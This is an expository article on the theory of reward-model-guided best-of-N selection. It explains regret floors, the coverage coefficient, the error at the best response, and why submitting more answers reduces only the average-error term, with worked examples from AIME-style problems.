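# The regret floor in reward-model-guided selection: which errors shrink with more candidates and which do not

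## Sampling, scoring and submitting candidates

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model produces N candidate answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The candidates differ in quality because language models choose their words partly at random. The procedure works well when the scores track real quality, but they do so only imperfectly. Since 2025, theorists have worked out how much answer quality can be lost to imperfect scoring, which part of that loss shrinks when the procedure submits several answers instead of one, and which part does not.

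Choosing among candidates is usually the hard part. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguished generating a correct answer from identifying it. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, because unit tests could pick out the attempt that worked. Maths word problems come with no such tests. On 128 of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct solution for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples each and for 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from selecting answers by majority vote or with a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

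### One problem, five hundred attempts

The AIME is an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For each problem of the 2024 contest, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, drew 500 solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, and scored each one with AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to grade mathematics. They then grouped the solutions by final answer and gave each group the average score of its members. Each candidate is therefore a final answer, such as 204, regardless of how many different solutions led to it.

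The language model that supplies the candidates is called the reference policy, written π_ref. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over answers. If about 25 in every 500 solutions end in the answer 204, π_ref gives 204 a probability of about 5%.

Each answer y has a true reward r*(y), which is its quality on a scale from 0 to 1. For a competition problem, the true reward is 1 if the number is right and 0 if it is wrong. For other tasks, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it can stand for passing a proof checker or for agreement with human preferences. The answer with the highest true reward is the best response, y*. Di and colleagues assume that there is only one such answer and that its true reward is 1.

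The selector has no access to the true reward. Early experiments with repeated sampling scored candidates against a known truth, but most uses of language models allow no such check, so a learned scorer, the reward model r̂, became standard (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). Best-of-N uses r̂ only to rank the finished candidates and does not change the language model.

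In an invented example, the correct answer is 204, and the average scores are 0.91 for 118, 0.88 for 204, and lower for every other number. A selector allowed one submission would submit 118 and get no credit, while a selector allowed two would submit both 118 and 204 and get full credit. Drawing 5,000 solutions instead of 500 would do little to help the single submission, since 118 would most likely still outscore 204, and the larger batch might include a rare wrong number that scores above both. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) bases its analysis on the fact that best-of-N with one submission succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. When a larger batch raises the winning score but the true reward stays flat or falls, this is usually called reward hacking.

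Regret puts a number on the loss. Write y_1, …, y_k for the k answers that the selector submits. Then

Regret = r*(y*) − E[ max( r*(y_1), …, r*(y_k) ) ]

The formula takes a maximum because only the best submitted answer counts. The E denotes an average over the randomness in sampling and any randomness in the selector. Suppose the best possible essay in a writing task has true reward 1 and the three submitted essays have true rewards 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The loss is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the two weaker essays don't affect it. The regret is the average of such losses over many repetitions, and it always lies between 0 and 1 on this scale.

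With k = 1 the maximum disappears, leaving ordinary Best-of-N, which Huang and colleagues study. Their comparison is slightly more general because they measure the loss against any policy one might hope to match, not only against the best response.

### How many to sample, how many to submit

N is the number of candidates the language model generates, and k is the number of answers the selector submits. Raising N takes more computing time, so Sriraman and Block measure a method's efficiency by N alone. Raising k requires more patience from whoever receives the answers. Programming contests penalize wrong submissions, so Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, let their system generate a large number of programs per problem but submit at most ten.

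Changing k while N stays fixed can substantially change the share of problems solved. In the AIME experiment, Best-of-N solved 53.3% of the problems when it submitted one answer and 73.3% when it submitted ten.

Everyday usage blurs the number of candidates sampled, N, and the number submitted, k. "Best of 32" nearly always means that N is 32 and k is 1. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* uses it this way when it reports a baseline of 38.1% for GPT-5 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad from choosing the best of 32 solutions. The letters also vary between papers. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines best-of-K as drawing K responses and returning the one that scores highest, so its K corresponds to N here. In *CARM* (2026), best-of-k asks whether at least one of k samples is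 correct, as if a perfect judge made the choice, which is equivalent to submitting all k. Li and colleagues write n@k for n submissions out of k samples, the reverse of the convention that Di and colleagues adopted later.

| Source | Expression | Candidates sampled | Answers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Best-of-N | N | 1 |
| *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* | best-of-K | K | 1 |
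| *CARM* | best-of-k | k | k, in effect |
| Li and colleagues | n@k | k | n |
| Di and colleagues | Pass@k inference | N | k |

In the theorem with a regret floor, k has the meaning given in the last row. It is not the N in "best of 32", so the theorem does not show that generating more candidates reduces the reward model's average error.

Pass@k, the metric in that last row, is the probability that at least one of k submitted answers is correct. When true rewards are either 0 or 1, the maximum in the regret formula is 1 if any of the k answers is correct and 0 otherwise, so regret is 1 minus Pass@k. The average regret of Best-of-N in the AIME experiment was therefore 46.7% with one submission and 26.7% with ten.

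In its older and still more common use, Pass@k involves no selector at all. The model generates k answers, all k go to the grader, and N equals k. Evaluators often do generate a larger pool of n answers, but only to steady the estimate. If c of the n are correct, the standard estimator is the chance that a random handful of k from the pool contains at least one correct answer:

Pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

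With ten answers, three of them correct, and k = 2, this gives 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Computing 1 − 0.7² from the observed success rate of 0.3 gives 0.51. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that this simpler method gives values that are too low on average.

A selector can greatly improve the chance of success. If a language model produces the right answer once in 1,000 draws on average, sampling ten answers and submitting all of them succeeds about 1% of the time. Sampling 5,000 and submitting the ten that the reward model ranks highest could succeed more than 99% of the time, if the reward model reliably ranked the right answer among those ten.

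### The coverage coefficient

How often the reference policy produces the best response is thus a quantity of its own. The theory records it as the coverage coefficient, C*. In general C* compares the reference policy with a target policy π*. It is the average, over answers drawn from π*, of the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y). If the target always gives the single best response, the numerator is 1 and only one answer counts, so the definition reduces to

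C* = 1 / π_ref(y*)

For an answer that the model produces once in 1,000 draws, π_ref(y*) is 0.001 and C* is 1,000. For the invented 204 above, which has a probability of 5%, C* is 20. A large coefficient is bad because it means the best response is rare.

C* also sets a rough scale for N, because a selector can only pick an answer that has been sampled. An answer with probability 1/C* appears at least once in N independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − 1/C*)^N. For C* = 1,000, this is 39% with 500 draws, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000.

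The coefficient is based on the model's actual probability, which can be estimated only roughly from a single batch. An answer with a true probability of 1 in 300 has a more than 10% chance of appearing exactly once in 1,000 draws, and so does an answer with a true probability of 1 in 5,000. Seeing an answer once in 1,000 draws is therefore weak evidence that C* is 1,000.

Brown and colleagues use "coverage" in a different sense from C*, to mean the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, which is Pass@k with every sample submitted. Their coverage rises with the number of samples and is better when high, whereas C* does not depend on the number of samples and is better when low.

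### What the bounds mean

Regret varies from problem to problem, and nobody knows in advance where a reward model will go wrong. Theorists therefore study the worst-case regret over a class of problems, such as all those with the same coverage coefficient and the same limits on the reward model's errors.

An upper bound concerns one method. It is a ceiling on that method's regret, valid for every problem in the class.

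A minimax lower bound states that for every possible method, some problem in the class makes its regret at least the stated level. That problem may differ from method to method. Suppose a prize is in one of ten identical boxes and a player may open three. Whatever rule the player follows, even a random one, some placement of the prize makes it fail at least 70% of the time. A player who always opens the first three boxes still wins whenever the prize is in one of them. Similarly, a method can have regret below the bound on a particular problem, either because it happens to suit that problem or because the problem is easy.

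Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this type for a single submitted answer. For any selection method, there are a true reward and a reward model on which the regret is at least

¼ · √(C* · ε_RM²)

where ε_RM is the average error, the root-mean-square gap between reward model and true reward over answers drawn from the reference policy. (The result needs C* to be at least 16.) Put in C* = 1,000 and an average error of 0.01, and the level is about 0.08. A reward model that is off by one hundredth on average can thus cost eight hundredths of true reward, whatever the selector does with its scores.

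*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) asks a related question about simulators and other stand-ins for expensive real tests, and describes the resulting guarantees as worst cases, not probabilities. In the robotics papers Viola examined, the highest published correlation between simulator and reality was 0.995. Even that correlation alone could not rule out a loss of 14.4 percentage points from choosing by simulator, though this does not mean that such a loss is likely.

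An upper and a lower bound match when they have the same formula up to a constant factor. Any future method can then improve the worst-case regret only by a constant factor. The worst-case regret is "of order" the shared formula, and a method that attains it is called minimax optimal. Some pairs of bounds, including the one below, match only if we also ignore logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly.

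The central result, from Di and colleagues in October 2025, is that the lowest worst-case regret any selector can achieve with k submitted answers is of order

ε_opt + √(C* · ε_RM² / k)

where ε_opt is the gap between reward model and true reward at the best response alone. The upper bound comes from a method called Best-of-Majority, which discards rarely sampled answers before it submits the k highest-scoring of the rest, and which needs N to be well above C*. N does not appear in the formula, and k divides only the average error.

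## Average error and error at the best response

Di and colleagues define the average error in that formula, ε_RM, through an assumption about each question:

E[ ( r*(y) − r̂(y) )² ] ≤ ε_RM²,  for y drawn from π_ref

One could estimate the left-hand side by drawing many answers from the reference policy, squaring the gap between score and true reward for each, and averaging the squares. Huang and colleagues define ε_RM as equal to the root-mean-square gap, while Di and colleagues define it as an upper bound on that gap. The examples below use the exact value. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so a gap of 0.2 on one draw in a hundred adds as much to the average as a gap of 0.02 on every draw.

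The average is over answers to a single question, so a reward model that does well on a whole benchmark can still have a large ε_RM on that question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI judges, whose accuracy varies with task difficulty. Forecasts based on accuracy pooled across tasks were biased, but those based on each task's own rates came within 0.2 points of simulated results.

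A second assumption defines the error at the best response:

| r*(y*) − r̂(y*) | = ε_opt

The reward model's scores also run from 0 to 1, so the model cannot overrate y*. The absolute value is therefore redundant, and ε_opt is 1 − r̂(y*), the amount by which the reward model underrates the best response. In the invented AIME example, the correct answer 204 scored 0.88, so ε_opt is 0.12.

### How large the error at the best response can be

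The average error limits the error at the best response, but only loosely. Written out as a sum over all possible answers, the mean squared gap is

Σ π_ref(y) · ( r*(y) − r̂(y) )²

No term in this sum is negative, so the term for y* can't exceed the total:

π_ref(y*) · ε_opt² ≤ ε_RM²

Since C* = 1/π_ref(y*), multiplying both sides by C* gives

ε_opt² ≤ C* · ε_RM²

Suppose that the reference policy produces the best response once in 1,000 draws, so C* = 1,000, and that the average error is 0.02. Then ε_opt can be at most √1,000 × 0.02, or about 0.63.

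Two different reward models fit this description. The first is off by 0.02 on every answer. It gives the best response 0.98, so its ε_opt is 0.02. The second scores every answer exactly right except the best response, which gets about 0.37 instead of 1, so its ε_opt is about 0.63. Its mean squared gap is 0.001 × 0.63², or about 0.0004, and the square root of that is about 0.02, the same average error as the first model's.

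The limit is tighter when the best response is more common. For the invented 204, with C* = 20, an average error of 0.02 allows an ε_opt of at most 0.09. At C* = 2,500, the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules out any error, so the reward model could give the best response a score of zero.

A small ε_opt puts almost no limit on the average error. A reward model that gives every answer a score of 1 has an ε_opt of zero, but its average error is close to 1 if nearly all answers are worthless.

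Huang and colleagues use a more general form of the inequality. For any policy π, the average gap over answers drawn from π is at most of order √(C · ε_RM²), where C is the coverage coefficient with π as the target. The inequality above is the special case where π always gives the best response. The general form covers any shift away from the distribution on which the average error was small, including the shift caused by best-of-N selection.

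There is some reason to expect a reward model to badly misjudge a best response that is rare. Developers commonly fit reward models to answers sampled from the reference policy, as Huang and colleagues note, and this directly lowers the average error. But if the best response appears once in 1,000 draws, it carries a thousandth of the weight in the fit, and even a training set with 500 answers to the same question would more often than not lack it. Di and colleagues likewise expect larger errors on rare answers, because the reward model had little training data on them.

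However, this argument is based on weights, not measurements. Reward models also learn from other questions, and a correct solution that is rare for one problem may resemble many correct solutions to others. The inequality gives an upper bound on ε_opt, but a real reward model's error may be far below it.

### Missing a good answer and overrating a bad one

A selector with one submission can lose true reward because the reward model scores the best response too low or because it scores another answer too high. Suppose the selector submits y_1 instead of y*. The loss, r*(y*) − r*(y_1), is exactly the sum of three parts:

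[ r*(y*) − r̂(y*) ] + [ r̂(y*) − r̂(y_1) ] + [ r̂(y_1) − r*(y_1) ]

The first bracket, ε_opt, is how much the reward model underrates the best response, and the last is how much it overrates the submitted answer. The middle bracket contains only the two responses' scores. It is zero or negative whenever y* is among the candidates and the selector submits the one with the highest score.

In the AIME example, the reward model scored the wrong answer, 118, at 0.91 and the correct answer, 204, at 0.88. The loss of 1 equals 0.12 from underrating 204, minus the 0.03 gap between the scores, plus 0.91 from overrating 118, so overrating accounts for nearly all of the loss.

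The reward model that is exact except at the best response can choose the wrong essay. It gives the best essay 0.37, so if the best of the other candidates has a true reward of 0.40, that candidate scores 0.40 and wins. The loss of 0.60 is 0.63 − 0.03 + 0, where 0.63 is how much the model underrated the best essay, 0.03 is the winner's lead in score, and the last term is 0 because no essay was overrated. On a competition problem, the same reward model would cause no loss, because every wrong answer would score 0 and 0.37 would still be the top score.

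ε_opt measures how far a score is from the truth, not how wrong the ranking is. A reward model that scores every essay 0.02 too low ranks them perfectly, yet its average error and its error at the best response are both 0.02. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) gives a bound for AI agents that choose among several attempts at a task. In this bound, an offset shared by all the attempts cancels, and the loss is at most the remaining error of the chosen attempt minus that of the best one.

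Overrating an answer can also cause a loss when ε_opt is zero. The best response then scores 1, and no answer can score higher, but others can tie with it. For example, a reward model might be exact except that it gives a score of 1 to an answer that has a true reward of 0.37 and is as rare as the best response. The model's average error is again 0.02. If both answers are in the pool, a selector that breaks ties at random and submits one answer loses 0.63 half the time. With two submissions, it submits both answers and loses nothing.

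Choosing the response with the highest score tends to pick one that is overrated. Jin, Yang and Wang, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), study how to choose actions from a fixed set of past data. In one of their examples, an action looks best only because the data contain very few trials of it. They call this effect spurious correlation, because the choice depends on the same errors that distort the estimates. Suppose 100 essays all have a true reward of 0.5, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest score will be about 0.75 on average, so the winning essay is overrated by about 0.25.

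The best response is different because which response is best doesn't depend on the scores. In the setting of Jin, Yang and Wang, the error at the best action averages zero over many datasets. Here the error can average zero only if it is always zero, because the cap at 1 means the best response can be underrated but not overrated.

Work on verifiers, which simply accept or reject an answer, has its own names for the two kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. Which is worse for best-of-N? Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that false positives are. Let p be the share of correct responses and α the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every correct response, the success rate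 of best-of-N with one submission approaches

p / ( p + (1 − p) · α )

as N grows. With p and α both at 10%, that is 53%. If the verifier makes only false negatives, the success rate approaches 100%, even when it rejects most correct responses.

This is compatible with a regret floor that comes from underrating, because the two results make different assumptions about correct responses. Agrawal and colleagues require the verifier to accept at least some of them, so a large enough batch will contain one that it accepts. Di and colleagues assume a single best response with a single score. If that score is too low, every further copy of the response gets the same low score.

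The right assumption depends on what counts as a candidate. If each written solution to an AIME problem is a candidate, many different candidates are correct, and one of them may well score high. In the experiment by Di and colleagues, each candidate was a final answer, scored by averaging the scores of all its solutions, so one high-scoring solution could not by itself get an underrated answer selected.

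Overrating seems to be the more common fault in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Agrawal and colleagues cite benchmark figures in which Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of incorrect ones. They partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are. The fault isn't universal, since GenPRM-7B caught 74% of incorrect steps and accepted only 52% of correct ones. None of these figures measures ε_opt, which is the error on the best complete answer rather than on individual steps.

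### Why "optimisation error" is a misleading name

ε_opt is the reward model's error at the optimal answer, which Di and colleagues call the "estimation error of reward at the optimal response". The subscript may suggest "optimisation error", but that name is misleading.

In learning theory, optimisation error is something else. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a trained predictor into three parts:

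E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

The approximation error, E_app, arises because the chosen family of functions may not contain the best possible predictor. The estimation error, E_est, arises because training minimizes the error on a finite sample rather than on the whole population. The optimization error, E_opt, arises because the training algorithm stops before it reaches the minimum on that sample. This error is about as large as the algorithm's stopping tolerance, and more computing time reduces it. Bottou and Bousquet point out that stopping early can help when time is short, because the time saved can be used to process more examples.

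The counterpart for best-of-N would be a failure to find the highest-scoring candidate. This error is zero, because one pass through the N scores finds the highest. ε_opt is the total error at y*, not just the part due to optimisation. It could come from any of the three sources in the reward model's own training, including a training run that stopped too soon. A more careful search through the same scores would not affect ε_opt, because it would not change the score of the best response.

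ε_opt corresponds to what Jin, Yang and Wang call "intrinsic uncertainty", the error at the best action, which they show no method can eliminate. They also have a term called optimisation error, but it corresponds to the middle bracket in the breakdown above, the difference between two scores. This difference is never positive for a rule that always takes the highest estimate.

A selector that does not always take the top-scoring candidate can make ranking errors of its own. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a soft version of best-of-N that picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β · r̂). A large β makes it behave like ordinary best-of-N, while β = 0 makes it pick at random. When the best response is unique, the paper's regret bound contains the term (log C*)/β. With C* = 1,000, this term is 0.69 at β = 10 and 0.07 at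 β = 100. It approaches zero as β grows, but ε_opt does not depend on β.

Departing from the reward model's ranking can help, and Aminian and colleagues recommend soft best-of-N for poor reward models. With only 118 and 204 in the pool, ordinary best-of-N always submits the wrong answer, while soft best-of-N with β = 10 submits the right one 43% of the time.

Failure to sample the best response is a separate problem, and it can occur even with a perfect reward model. Di and colleagues construct a case with one right and one wrong answer, both scored correctly, so ε_RM and ε_opt are zero. The selector still fails whenever all N draws give the wrong answer. Raising N makes this failure rarer but does not change ε_opt.

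An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) separates the loss due to sampling from the loss due to scoring. It used 512 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with 32 sampled solutions each. A perfect verifier solved 77.2% of the problems. The other 22.8% had no correct solution among their samples, so that loss came from sampling. A verifier that checked only the format of the solutions solved 21.3%, barely more than the 20.9% expected from picking one at random. Both verifiers chose from the same solutions, so the gap of about 56 points between them came from scoring alone.

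## Why average error matters less as more answers are submitted

Best-of-Majority is Best-of-N with a filter in front: answers that appear only rarely among the N candidates drop out before the scores count. In the version that Di and colleagues analyse, the selector takes these steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy.
2. Compute the frequency of each distinct answer, which is the share of the N draws that produced it.
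3. Discard every answer whose frequency is below a threshold α.
4. Score the remaining answers with the reward model.
5. Submit the k remaining answers with the highest scores, or all of them if k or fewer remain.

With α = 0 the filter keeps everything, and the method is ordinary Best-of-N. The upper bound uses α = 3/(4C*), which is three quarters of the best response's probability. The invented answer 204 has probability 5%, so C* is 20 and the threshold is 3.75%, or 19 copies in a batch of 500.

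Suppose the batch contains 60 copies of the wrong answer 118 with an average score of 0.91, 26 copies of the correct answer 204 with an average of 0.88, and a single copy of the wrong answer 731 with a score of 0.95. Best-of-N with two submissions submits 731 and 118, so it fails. Best-of-Majority discards 731 because it is rare, then submits 118 and 204. With only one submission it would also fail, because 118 is overrated but common enough to pass the filter.

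### Why the filter drops rare answers

A small average error limits the reward model's error much more tightly on common answers than on rare ones. The argument used to bound ε_opt applies to any single answer. If the reference policy produces an answer with probability p, the reward model's error on it is at most ε_RM/√p. This limit grows as p shrinks, until it no longer rules out any error.

A high score is therefore better evidence of quality for a common answer than for a very rare one, whose score could be all error. Di and colleagues describe the filter as an instance of pessimism, a reinforcement learning principle that favours cautious estimates where data are scarce. Huang and colleagues had applied a softer version of the principle to the case of a single submitted answer. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, discards answers that score below a cutoff and picks among the rest with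 probability proportional to π_ref(y) times the amount by which the score exceeds the cutoff. The parameter β limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chances. At β = 0.01 the limit is a factor of about 100, so an answer the language model gives once in 10,000 draws has at most about a 1% chance of selection.

Filtering can discard the right answer, since that answer may be rare. The threshold has to be below the probability of the best response, which nobody knows in advance, so the proof can use 3/(4C*) but anyone applying the method has to guess. The filter also works only when answers recur. Five hundred essays will all differ in wording, so each has a frequency of 0.2%, and any threshold above that removes them all. Competition mathematics suits the method because many different solutions end in the same number.

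### Frequency alone is not enough

Frequency is useful evidence, but majority voting relies on it entirely, submitting the k most frequent answers without needing a reward model. Di and colleagues prove that its regret can stay large however many candidates it has, even when a perfect reward model is available.

Suppose k = 3 and C* = 20. The best response has a probability of 5%. Three mediocre answers, each with a true reward of 0.5, have a probability of 10% each, and a worthless answer has the remaining 65%. In a large batch, the best response is the fifth most common, so majority voting submits the worthless answer and two mediocre ones, for a regret of 0.5. Raising N makes this outcome more certain. Five submissions would include the best response, but for a larger k, majority voting fails in the same way on a different problem with more mediocre answers. Such a problem exists whenever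 C* is at least 2k + 1. Its regret is at least 1/4 once N reaches 9C* · log(2k + 2), which is about 375 draws in this example, and approaches a value of at least 1/2 as N grows further.

Weighted majority voting does use the scores, ranking answers by frequency multiplied by an increasing function of the score, but it can still fail. If the weight is the score itself, it fails when the mediocre answers have a probability of 20% each. Each then gets 20% × 0.5 = 10%, against 5% × 1 = 5% for the best response, so the selector submits the three mediocre answers. With steeper weights, the failure occurs only when the best response is rarer. With a weight of exp(10 · r̂), the mediocre answers have to be almost 300 times as common as the best one, so with k = 3 the construction works only for a C* of about 890 or more.

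Best-of-Majority works on the original example. In a large batch, the best response, at 5%, clears the 3.75% threshold, and an accurate reward model ranks it first among the answers that pass.

For answers that are either right or wrong, *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows the failure with a short proof based on the law of large numbers. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. If some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that majority voting with one submission picks the correct answer therefore goes to zero.

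This is a worst case, and on real benchmarks voting often does well. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies the limit of majority voting as N grows, where the selector always returns the model's most frequent answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose as N went from about 10 to 100 on all four mathematics and science benchmarks plotted. On the 2025 AIME, its accuracy in the limit was 90.0%. More votes can't help with the other 10% of problems, because the model's most frequent answer to them is wrong, but a different reference policy can help. Mixing in samples from a weaker model, which reached only 73.0% by itself, raised accuracy to 93.3%.

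Voting and scoring tend to fail on different problems. *Compare to Correct* (2026) contrasts voting with a form of best-of-N that selects the single most confident solution. This form of best-of-N can choose a wrong solution with unusually high confidence over a correct answer with broad support, while voting can miss a correct answer that does well in pairwise comparisons but has fewer copies. The paper's remedy is to add pairwise comparisons to the vote count. Best-of-Majority combines voting and scoring more crudely, using frequency to decide which answers are eligible and the reward model to choose among them.

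### The upper bound, step by step

With the threshold 3/(4C*), Di and colleagues prove that the regret of Best-of-Majority satisfies

Regret ≤ ε_opt + √(4C* · ε_RM² / k) + 5C* · exp( −N / (32C*) )

Most of the proof assumes that the filter worked, meaning it kept every answer whose probability is at least 1/C* and dropped every answer whose probability is below 1/(4C*). It may keep or drop answers in between. The last term in the bound accounts for the batches in which the filter failed.

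The best response, y*, has a probability of exactly 1/C*, so it passes a working filter. If the selector submits y*, the loss is zero. If it doesn't, more than k answers must have passed the filter, since otherwise the selector would have submitted them all. Each of the k submitted answers must also have scored at least as high as y*.

The three-part breakdown of the loss now applies to each submitted answer y_i separately:

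r*(y*) − r*(y_i) = ε_opt + [ r̂(y*) − r̂(y_i) ] + [ r̂(y_i) − r*(y_i) ]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because y_i scored at least as high as y*. Write Δ_i for the size of the reward model's error on y_i, ignoring its sign. The loss from submitting y_i alone is then at most ε_opt + Δ_i. Only the best submitted answer counts, so the loss from submitting all k is the smallest of the individual losses:

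Loss ≤ ε_opt + min( Δ_1, …, Δ_k )

The smallest of k numbers is never more than their root mean square. For errors of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, for example, the smallest is 0.05 and the root mean square is 0.18. This step makes the bound much looser, but it replaces a quantity that nobody can control with one that the average error limits.

The filter supplies that limit. Every submitted answer has a probability of at least 1/(4C*), so 4C* · π_ref(y_i) is at least 1, and multiplying a squared error by it can only make the result larger:

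( Δ_1² + … + Δ_k² ) / k ≤ (4C*/k) · ( π_ref(y_1) · Δ_1² + … + π_ref(y_k) · Δ_k² )

The last bracket contains k of the terms in the sum that defines the mean squared gap. The complete sum is at most ε_RM², so the right-hand side is at most 4C* · ε_RM² / k. Taking the square root gives

Loss ≤ ε_opt + √(4C* · ε_RM² / k)

We can treat ε_RM² as a budget for squared errors. Suppose C* is 20 and ε_RM is 0.02, so the budget is 0.0004. The rarest answers that can pass a working filter have a probability of 1.25%, and overrating one of them by 0.18 uses up the budget. To spoil four submissions, the reward model has to overrate four different answers, and it can then overrate each by only 0.09. With ten submissions, the limit is less than 0.06 each. Because the budget applies to squared errors, halving the second term in the bound takes four times as many submissions.

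The argument depends on both the filter and the requirement that the k answers differ. Submitting the same wrong answer four times would use the budget only once. Without the filter, the submitted answers could be as rare as one in N, and N would replace C*, which is why Best-of-N does worse with very large batches.

### Why nothing averages the error at the best response

The k overratings in the proof are errors on k different answers, and only one of them needs to be small. ε_opt is the same in all k comparisons, so submitting more answers does not reduce it. It is the amount by which the reward model underrated the optimal answer, which lowered the score that every other answer had to beat.

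An example is translating a short phrase, where partial credit is possible. The best translation has a true reward of 1 but a score of 0.95. Ten other translations have a true reward of 0.96, and the reward model scores each of them exactly right. All eleven are equally common, and everything else is worthless. A selector with one submission loses 0.04, and so does a selector with ten, because all ten submissions go to the translations that score 0.96. Those scores have no error for extra submissions to reduce. An eleventh submission would include the best translation, but, as with majority voting, for any larger k we can construct a problem with more near-misses. The matching lower bound uses problems of this kind.

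Keeping ε_opt separate is what makes the benefit of k visible. Since ε_opt is at most √(C* · ε_RM²), one could replace it with that limit and write the whole bound in terms of the average error:

Loss ≤ √(C* · ε_RM²) · ( 1 + 2/√k )

This bound is correct, but it hardly improves with k. Going from one submission to a hundred lowers the bracket only from 3 to 1.2. According to Di and colleagues, the proof that Huang and colleagues use for one submitted answer bounds the error at the best response in this way. That does no harm when k is 1, because the other term is equally large. With many submissions, the best-response term dominates and hides the 1/√k improvement.

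With C* = 20 and ε_RM = 0.02, ε_opt can be from 0 to 0.09. If ε_opt is 0.05, the first two terms sum to 0.23 for one submission, 0.14 for four and 0.11 for ten. If it is zero, they sum to 0.18, 0.09 and 0.06. So two reward models with the same average error can have very different upper bounds on regret when k is large.

### The sampling term

The remaining term, 5C* · exp(−N/(32C*)), is an upper bound on the probability that the filter fails. Regret is at most 1, so these failures add at most their probability to the average regret. The term depends on N, but not on k or either of the reward model's errors.

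The filter can fail by dropping a common answer or by keeping a rare one. At most C* answers can be common, meaning they have a probability of 1/C* or more, because probabilities add up to 1. A Chernoff bound limits how likely an observed frequency is to fall far from the true probability. For each common answer, it gives a chance of at most exp(−N/(32C*)) that the frequency falls below three quarters of 1/C*. Adding these chances shows that the filter drops a common answer with probability at most C* · exp(−N/(32C*)).

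Rare answers are harder to handle because a language model might have thousands of them for the same question, and adding up a small chance for each could give a total too large to be useful. Di and colleagues therefore pack the rare answers into bins, each with a total probability of at most 1/(2C*). They open a new bin only when no existing bin has room for the next answer. Every rare answer has a probability below 1/(4C*), so every existing bin is then more than half full. This limits the number of bins to 4C*, however many rare answers there are. A rare answer can reach the threshold only if its whole bin does, and a bin's expected frequency is at most two thirds of the threshold. Each bin's chance of reaching the threshold is at most exp(−N/(20C*)). Adding the chances of both kinds of failure and rounding up gives the factor of 5C*.

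The term falls exponentially once N is well above C*, but its constants make it a loose bound. For C* = 20, it is above 1, and so useless, until N is nearly 3,000. It is 0.04 at 5,000 draws and about 0.00002 at 10,000. The risk in a real batch is much smaller. An answer with a 5% chance of being drawn falls below the 3.75% threshold in about 9% of batches of 500 draws and about 0.3% of batches of 2,000.

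How large does N have to be for the sampling term to stop mattering? The theorem asks for

N ≥ 16C* · log( k · C* / ε_RM² )

At that size, the sampling term is at most 5 · √(C* · ε_RM² / k). This has the same form as the second term, so the complete bound is ε_opt + 7 · √(C* · ε_RM² / k). With C* = 20 and ε_RM = 0.02, this takes about 3,500 candidates for one submission and 4,200 for ten. N grows only with the logarithm of k, so additional submissions need few extra candidates. Choosing N does not require knowing ε_RM, because any target accuracy can replace it in the logarithm.

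### Scaling-monotonic methods

Once the sampling term has vanished, drawing still more candidates does Best-of-Majority no harm in the bound. Huang and colleagues introduced the word "scaling-monotonic" for this kind of behaviour, and Di and colleagues turned it into a formal definition. Hold k, the question and C* fixed. A method is scaling-monotonic if, for every δ > 0, there are an ε_0 > 0 and an N_0 such that

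Regret ≤ δ  whenever N ≥ N_0 and ε_RM ≤ ε_0

A single ε_0 has to work for every N above N_0. Best-of-N fails because any fixed average error above zero can cause large regret once N is large enough. Majority voting also fails, because its regret can be at least 1/4 even when the average error is zero, so no ε_0 is small enough for a δ below 1/4.

For Best-of-Majority, suppose that δ is 0.1 and C* is 20. The first two terms of its bound add up to at most 3 · √(C* · ε_RM²), which is below 0.05 if the average error is at most 0.0037. The sampling term is below 0.05 once N reaches 4,900, so the three terms together stay below 0.1 for every larger N. The same calculation works for any other δ.

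A method with a regret floor can pass this test because the definition requires small regret only when the reward model's average error is small. Since C* is fixed, the inequality ε_opt² ≤ C* · ε_RM² then forces ε_opt to be small too. In the example, an average error of at most 0.0037 limits ε_opt to 0.017. A reward model with an ε_opt of 0.05 must have an average error of at least 0.011, so the condition excludes it, and its floor of 0.05 can remain at every N.

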